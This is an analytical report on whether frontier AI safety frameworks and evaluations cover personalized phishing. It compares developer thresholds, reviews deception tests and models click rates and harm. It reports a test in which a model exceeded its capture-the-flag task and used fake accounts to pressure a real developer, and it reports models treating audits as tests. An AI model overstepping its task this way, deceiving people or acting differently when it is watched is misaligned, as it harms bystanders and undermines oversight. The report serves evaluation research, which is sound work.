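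OpenAI's loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that phished people for money without being told to might qualify. One following a criminal's instructions probably would not, because the category concerns models that humans cannot reliably direct or shut down. In all the phishing experiments on real people, the agents did what their operators wanted.

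The document has a much lower severity threshold than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The threshold remains in version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April 2026.

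A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The company labels the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

A single lure fits this definition poorly. Nora might click the link without changing any important belief, and she receives one email instead of interacting with a model over time. A romance scam in which a model talks to the victim for weeks fits better. Google DeepMind does not list the high-stakes contexts it has in mind, so it is also unclear whether losing one's savings would count.

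A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. This includes help with preparing an attack, and reconnaissance is a form of preparation. But the attack must have a high impact, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for "high impact" or "severe scale". The threshold would probably cover help with a tailored lure used to get into a hospital's network, but probably not one used to empty one person's bank account.

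Version 3.1 also introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Large-scale fraud could fit under it. So far Google DeepMind has set such levels for weapons and for AI systems that might undermine human control, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation. It may add more as its threat modelling develops.

### Anthropic's focus on the most severe harms

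Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. The capability thresholds in version 3.4, in force since July 2026, concern the production of chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research in key fields, and misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

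A personalized phishing message does not fit any of these thresholds. The threshold for misaligned AI involves deception, but by a model that carries out sabotage and makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, and to its research on AI's effects on society. It uses separate documents to comply with laws that define catastrophic risk with specific figures.

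Risks outside these thresholds can still have safeguards. For example, Anthropic bans accounts it catches phishing. But a risk covered by the thresholds calls for a reasoned case that it is under control, and Anthropic has to report publicly on how it manages such risks. A usage policy that bans phishing does not by itself require anyone to measure how well a new model can phish.

### Meta's category for scams

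In April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* with the longer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The 2025 framework listed large-scale fraud and scams among its catastrophic cyber outcomes. The new framework keeps this outcome and calls it Cyber 3.

Cyber 3 covers large-scale casualties or significant financial loss to individuals or organizations through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". The threat scenario includes phishing, impersonation and "pig butchering", in which scammers build a relationship with a victim before taking their money. AI would automate steps such as choosing victims, writing messages and moving the money, making the scams significantly cheaper or faster than is possible without frontier AI.

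Meta also includes spear-phishing under another outcome, Cyber 1, which concerns break-ins that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. It lists the ability to write highly targeted phishing at massive scale "with a high success rate". Meta does not specify the rate, so it is unclear whether the 10% of staff who clicked in Braunschweig would count as high.

Under Meta's Cyber 1 outcome, a persuasive lure is a way into an organization's network, whereas under Cyber 3 the scam itself is the harm. But Meta's two example abilities for Cyber 3 are moving money through chains of accounts and running tens of thousands of realistic online accounts. Meta evidently expects these to be among the main obstacles for scammers. This is consistent with the economic model of AI phishing, which left out the work of turning a click into money.

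The testing rules also differ. For Cyber 1 and a third outcome about finding software flaws, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles. If a model succeeds less than 75% of the time in every type of puzzle, even with ten attempts at each, Meta gives it the lowest risk rating without running harder tests. A model that wrote excellent lures but was bad at hacking could get that rating, though this combination is less likely now than in 2024 because current models are good at both writing and code.

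For Cyber 3, experts identify the largest obstacles that scammers face, then design tests for the abilities that might remove them. The framework sets no score in advance. This lets Meta respond to changes in how scammers work, but outsiders cannot tell from the text how good at phishing a model would have to be to meet the threshold. If Meta concluded that a model could substantially contribute to large-scale scams, it would have to add safeguards before releasing it.

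Meta and OpenAI reached different conclusions from nearly the same criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier Meta framework informed its own list, and Meta still requires that a risk be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. They differ mainly in how they define a catastrophe. OpenAI requires hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Meta requires "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects and gives no figure. Meta can therefore include scams, although it writes elsewhere that gradual harms may not qualify.

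### Government texts

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework describes cyber offence in almost the same words.

The definitions of harmful manipulation differ more. The code covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, which are the methods of spear-phishing. But the targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A tailored lure to a finance minister might qualify, and so, arguably, could a campaign that wrote individually to millions of people, but a lure sent only to Nora would not. OpenAI's definition leaves out personalized targeting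 and emphasizes politics, so it is further from phishing than the code's.

The United States drew a similar line in a national security memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. It directed the US AI Safety Institute to test models for their ability to aid offensive cyber operations and the development of biological and chemical weapons. It also asked the institute for guidance on societal risks, such as the harassment or impersonation of individuals, but not for tests of each model's abilities in that area. A lure made to look as if it came from Nora's orchestra would probably fall under societal risks.

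When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also created a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and named fraud among the crimes of concern. The team does research and sets no thresholds that developers must observe.

### The categories compared

The last column of the table shows where a tailored lure sent to one person would fall. Entries marked "unclear" or "probably" are interpretations, because most of the texts do not mention this case.

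| Source | Category | What it counts | Severity threshold | Deception of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 (replaced) | Persuasion | Convincing people to change beliefs or act, including social engineering | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or severe harm to many people | Inside, at a level that allowed release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Cybersecurity | Automated attacks on protected systems, exploitation of software flaws | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Unclear |
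| OpenAI, governance framework | Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident | Unclear |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Harmful manipulation | Influence operations, election interference | As above | Probably outside |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Help with high-impact cyberattacks | "Severe scale", no figure | Probably outside, unless it leads to such an attack |
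| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Systematic change of beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | "Severe scale", no figure | Probably outside |
| Anthropic | Thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | Abilities that could lead to global catastrophe | Most severe harms, such as existential threats | Outside these thresholds |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Break-ins at organizations | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, no figure | Inside as a way into a network |
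| Meta | Cyber 3 | Large-scale fraud, extortion and scams | As above | Inside as part of a large operation |
| EU code | Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | No figure | Unclear |
| EU code | Harmful manipulation | Deception of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | No figure | Outside, unless the person makes such decisions |

The cyber categories mostly cover software and networks, as Jackson and colleagues also found. A lure counts when it enables a larger attack. If an agent emails an engineer at a power company about the engineer's choir, and the engineer's click lets an attacker shut down the grid, the deception is part of a catastrophic cyberattack. An equally good email to Nora is not, but it requires the same ability from the model, so a developer that tested for the first case would also learn about the second.

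The manipulation categories mostly cover public opinion, elections and high-stakes decisions. They were written for deception that does damage by changing what many people believe, whereas phishing does damage through a single action by the victim, who may realize the mistake a minute later.

Developers have good reasons to keep ordinary fraud out of these frameworks. OpenAI argues that a high bar for inclusion gives the most severe risks the attention they deserve, and says its other safety measures address many lesser harms. A threshold for phishing could also be hard to act on, since refusals hinder honest users and attackers can download models that already write usable phishing messages.

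The case for including fraud depends on how one adds up the losses. OpenAI's governance framework sets a threshold of $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and the average complaint about business email compromise in 2024 was for about $129,000. About 7,750 thefts of that size would add up to $1 billion, but the framework does not specify whether thefts by one automated campaign would count as one incident. The threshold would be much easier to reach if losses were added up by model instead. If a single model had contributed to just over a third of that year's recorded losses from business email compromise, the losses linked to it would have exceeded $1 billion.

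## What frontier tests have measured and whether there is a gap

Developers and outside evaluators have run several tests in which a model tries to deceive an individual. None of the results described below includes a click rate for tailored lures sent to people the model had researched itself, which the academic field experiments measured. The tests closest to phishing were run in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now long out of date.

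### Early tests

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by the evaluation organization ARC Evals (now METR), tested four agents built from GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks. One of the more complex tasks was to carry out a phishing attack from start to finish, including researching the target and creating a fake website. The agents could complete only the easiest tasks. The evaluators warned that their results put no upper limit on the risk, because someone could build a more capable agent from the same model.

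Google tested its models on real people, but the tests didn't involve researching those people. According to *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first Gemini models, Google studied whether two of the models could persuade or deceive people in one-on-one conversations. *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on a later family of models, gives results for a test called Hidden Agenda, in which participants recruited online chatted with a model that was secretly trying to get them to click a link, find some information or run code.

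| Model | Clicked the link | Found the information | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 12% | 17% |

Ultra, the larger of the two 1.0 models, got less than half as many clicks as Pro but did better on the other two tasks, so a developer that tested only one kind of deception could easily rank its models wrongly. The click rates are also hard to compare with those for phishing emails. Participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot and had little reason to distrust a link it gave them, whereas Nora Feld would be getting an email from a stranger.

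Meta's spear-phishing test in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) uses simulated victims instead of human ones. One language model generates detailed victim profiles, and another plays each victim in a conversation with the model being tested. People and a language model then grade the attempt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports success in 24% of attempts for Llama 3 70B and 14% for the much larger Llama 3 405B. But Llama 3 70B also played the victim and judged whether each attack had worked. It may have been more susceptible to text in its own style, or rated it more favorably, so the test does not show that the smaller model was better at phishing.

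OpenAI tested persuasion while it was still a tracked category. Its system card for the o1 model, published in December 2024, compared the model's arguments with people's arguments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In another test, called MakeMePay, a model played a con artist and tried to talk a second model into donating money. This is close to fraud, but the victim was again a model, so there was no public record to research.

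### What recent system cards cover

The system cards that developers publish with new models now describe much harder cyber tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports four, all of which involve finding or exploiting software flaws and none of which requires the model to deceive anyone. In one, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

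The card does include a test of large-scale deception. Anthropic told a version of the model that refuses less often to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. The campaign aimed to discourage people from voting in one scenario and to inflame divisions between groups in the other. At the hardest level, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32.

These scores are in the range for the higher of Anthropic's two tiers of harmful manipulation. To reach this tier, a model must run influence operations with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships and exploit people's trust. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the model scored too close to the maximum for the test to still separate levels of ability, and because Claude had simulated all the people the campaign was meant to influence.

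Other tests in the card measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 refused about 86% of 112 malicious tasks on a computer, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 5. Some of the tasks involved surveillance or unauthorized data collection. Refusal rates don't measure how good a lure the model would write for an attacker it failed to refuse.

None of the card's headings mentions phishing, fraud or finding people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the next version's card, also has a heading for influence campaigns but none for phishing. The commentary concentrates on what is new, so it could have left out an unchanged phishing test. Developers may also test phishing under other headings, or without publishing the results.

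### Why cyber and persuasion tests miss the skill

Most cyber tests use simulated networks or copies of real software, where success is easy to check. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, a model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of data. These tests also don't require human participants or approval from an ethics board. But the networks contain no people, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell a target from someone else with the same name.

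One such test reached real people by accident. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with internet access and with its cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This protects bystanders, but researchers who want to study how models deceive people will have to design a test for that purpose.

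Persuasion tests involve people, but many measure changes of opinion. In one test reported in *Gemma 2*, models that tried to shift participants' beliefs were more persuasive when telling the truth than when lying. In another, talking to a chatbot did not significantly change how much people wanted to donate, compared with simply asking them. However, 43% of people clicked a link when Gemini 1.0 Pro tried to get them to, which suggests that the other two results understate how well models can deceive people.

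The results are compatible because someone can click on a lure without changing their mind. Nora already believes that the concert is in the spring and that she will need her part. The lure has to fit those beliefs, and a model that is bad at arguing for falsehoods may still be good at writing a lure that fits them.

### What a simulated victim can stand in for

Simulating the victim costs little, avoids participant fatigue and puts no one's money at risk. Testers can use a simulated victim to check whether a model keeps its story consistent over a long conversation, and to compare two versions of a model under the same conditions. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* acknowledges that simulation gives more approximate results than a well-designed study with people.

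A test with invented victims leaves out most of the reconnaissance, because the victim's profile comes ready-made. Everything in the profile is true of the invented person, so the attacker cannot find an outdated page or confuse two people with the same name. Such a test would therefore have missed a weakness of Maroni's system, which often profiled the wrong person.

A simulated Nora would also have only the information in her profile. The real Nora knows that her orchestra arranges everything in a group chat, which might give the lure away. But she may open the email between two others at the end of a long day, while a model processes every word. These differences could make a simulated victim either harder or easier to deceive than a person, so testers can't correct for them by adjusting the score in one direction.

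Even success against one model may not carry over to another. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle email, tests this by trying phishing techniques optimized against one model on other models. The agents are the intended targets, not stand-ins for people. The benchmark's scoring would also work poorly for people because it counts ignoring a phishing email as detecting it, and a person may ignore an email because they are busy.

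The model being tested may also recognize that its victim isn't real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The audits covered behaviour in general, and cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changes it. A model that recognized a simulated Nora might put less effort into deceiving her, or be more willing to do it.

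### The case for a gap

Outside academics, working with models already on sale, showed that AI could match human experts at getting people to click phishing links. A developer that relies on such studies learns how well its model deceives people only after customers, including criminals, have started using it.

This is a good argument about timing, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the models were, since AI matched the experts only in a small experiment, and in Braunschweig it did much worse than a person. The academic work does show that developers could run such tests themselves, since a small team has done so.

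Another argument is that each half of the attack looks harmless when tested alone. A search engine can look up Nora, and an orchestra librarian would write to her about viola parts. *Gemini* lists separate tests for cyber ability and persuasion, and neither combines research on a person with a message to that person. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of testing in general because it ignores how capabilities interact and how an attack would unfold, citing *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) in support.

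The objection is sound, but separate tests could overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it. A model that is good at finding facts and at persuasion might still write poor lures because it can't choose which facts to use. This may be what happened with the long profiles in Braunschweig. Developers can tell without a special test that a current model can read a few web pages and write an email, but they need one to find out how many people would fall for the email.

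### The case against a gap

Meta's framework already covers fraud, which addresses the gap if the tests Meta designs for scams include phishing. The main frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not clearly cover the phishing of ordinary people.

Developers can also cite their usage policies and the monitoring that enforces them. Monitoring can reveal things that no test before release could, such as one account writing to thousands of strangers. But it doesn't cover models that attackers run privately. Email providers and banks would also want to know when a new model is better at phishing than the last one, and monitoring gives no warning of that.

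Phishing harms each victim too little to count as a catastrophe under most developers' definitions. This low severity is a good reason not to hold back a model merely because it writes convincing lures, but a weaker reason not to measure how well it writes them. The total harm depends on how many people attackers can reach and how many of them respond, and a developer that has measured neither is only assuming that the total is small. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of the frameworks, arguing that developers who focus on novel and extreme attacks may overlook gradual improvements in common techniques that could shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

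The Braunschweig experiment showed that models anyone can download are already good enough for spear-phishing, so no developer can prevent such attacks by withholding a better model. However, a model that wrote lures as good as the researcher's in that experiment would more than double the number of clicks from the same people.

Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also hide a large change over time. Each model may be slightly better at phishing than the one before, so no single release seems to matter. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. They also criticize developers for neglecting comparisons with people and with non-AI tools.

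There seems to be a gap in what developers measure and publish, but there is much less evidence that the frameworks leave out a catastrophic risk. If a test showed that a new model was excellent at phishing, the sensible response might be to improve monitoring and warn banks without delaying the release.

### Combining the parts into one estimate

Jackson and colleagues propose that developers estimate such risks with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a set of probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it. For n variables, the probability of any combination of values is

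> P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The "parents" of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the rest.

One paper uses phishing as its example and lays out a network of variables leading to whether an employee opens a malicious email. Some variables help the attacker, such as a model's command of language, and others help the defender, such as email filtering. The paper gives the network's structure but no fitted probabilities, because extracting these from the available studies would take a lot more work.

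Figures from Braunschweig can fill in a much smaller network. Suppose that an attacker sends tailored lures to everyone for whom an agent finds public information and generic lures to everyone else, and that all the messages arrive. Then

> P(click) = P(profile) × P(click | tailored lure) + P(no profile) × P(click | generic lure)

An agent found public information on 51.8% of staff. These people clicked on 5.9% of the generic lures delivered to them, 10.4% of the AI-tailored ones and 24.2% of the researcher's. The remaining staff clicked on 3.6% of the generic lures they received.

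| Scenario | Click rate across all staff |
|---|---|
| Generic lures for everyone | 4.8% |
| AI-tailored lures for people with a profile | 7.1% |
| The same, but with profiles for 80% of staff | 9.0% |
| Profiles for 51.8%, with lures as good as the researcher's | 14.3% |

AI tailoring raises the click rate for the whole staff by about half. The gain is 1.8-fold among people with public information, but nearly half the staff get generic lures either way, which lowers the overall gain. The sensitivity analysis in the last two rows shows that better lures would add far more clicks than finding public information on more people, assuming those people respond to tailored lures as the others did.

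Test results can then update the estimate. Suppose that testers think a new model's lures are equally likely to be as good as the Braunschweig models' (a 10.4% click rate) or the researcher's (24.2%). They send 100 tailored lures to similar people and get 20 clicks. The likelihood of this result at a click rate of p is proportional to

> p²⁰ × (1 − p)⁸⁰

The observed result is about 33 times as likely if the click rate is 24.2% as if it is 10.4%. This raises the probability that the model is as good as the researcher from 50% to 97%, and the expected click rate across the staff from 10.7% to 14.1%. A real network would include a range of click rates instead of just two.

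To get from clicks to harm, the network also needs the scale of the attack. Murray and colleagues combine four factors in their models of cyber risk:

> expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

A phishing message's probability of success is its click rate multiplied by its conversion rate. With the 2.35% conversion rate and $136 payoff from the economic model by Heiding and colleagues, AI tailoring adds about 7.5 cents of expected losses per message. Attackers would have to send about 13 billion messages to add $1 billion in losses, the level in OpenAI's governance framework. The model's high and low conversion rates give a range of 4 billion to 53 billion messages.

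The conversion rate changes the answer by a factor of 13, while the click rate across the staff differs only by a factor of two between the Braunschweig models and the researcher. The number of attackers is also unknown. Even an excellent test of a model's phishing would leave most of this uncertainty. Nine cybersecurity experts who gave estimates for Murray and colleagues also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of success.

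A network's estimates also depend on its inputs. If the tailored lures had the 54% click rate that Heiding and colleagues found among their volunteers, the click rate across the Braunschweig staff would come out at about 30% instead of 7%. In Murray and colleagues' nine models, AI appears especially helpful for gaining initial access to a computer network, a stage that includes phishing. But they infer the effect of AI from scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks that don't involve deceiving anyone. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

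### What an adequate test would measure

An adequate test would measure how accurate the model's profiles are, how its lures compare with a skilled person's, and how much each additional click costs. It would need participants from many occupations who had agreed to let an agent look them up and to receive simulated phishing at some point over several months. Knowing about the test would make participants warier than usual and lower the click rates, but comparisons between lures would still be fair because this would apply to every kind of lure. The long period would also make participants less likely to expect any single email.

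Participants could check their own profiles afterwards, as the volunteers did for Chen and colleagues. The testers would report how often the agent found the right person, what share of its facts was true and how many people it found nothing about. They would also have to start the agent with the same kind of information about each person, such as a name or an email address.

For the human baseline, a skilled person would research and write to each participant individually, with the same starting point and a recorded amount of time. Exchanging the profiles would show where any difference comes from:

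| | Model writes the lure | Person writes the lure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's profile | Fully automated attack | Effect of a human writer |
| Person's profile | Effect of human research | Fully human attack |

A fifth group would receive a generic lure on a similar topic, which the experiment in Braunschweig lacked.

The number of participants depends on the difference that the testers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

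> n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference as large as the one in Braunschweig, 24.2% against 10.4%, would take about 114 people in each of five groups, or 570 in all. Telling 20% from 15% would take about 900 in each group. A developer could reasonably run the smaller test before a major release. After checking that simulated victims and real people gave similar results for the same lures, it could use simulated victims to decide which models to test on people.

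The cost should include the time people spend supervising the agent, since the profit in the economic model depends on it. The testers would also need to run the model without its safeguards, to measure what it can do, and with them, to measure how much of that ability a customer could use.

Consent also limits what the test can cover. Nora can agree to receive a lure about her orchestra, but she can't consent for the conductor it might name. The testers would have to leave out facts about other people, although a coworker's name may be one of the most effective details. The link would lead to an explanation of the study, so the test would not measure how often a click leads to a loss.

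Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds are useful only if they lead to specific decisions. So a developer would have to decide before the test how to act on the result. For example, it might commit to warning email providers and banks before releasing the model if the model's lures matched an expert's and cost less than a dollar per additional click.
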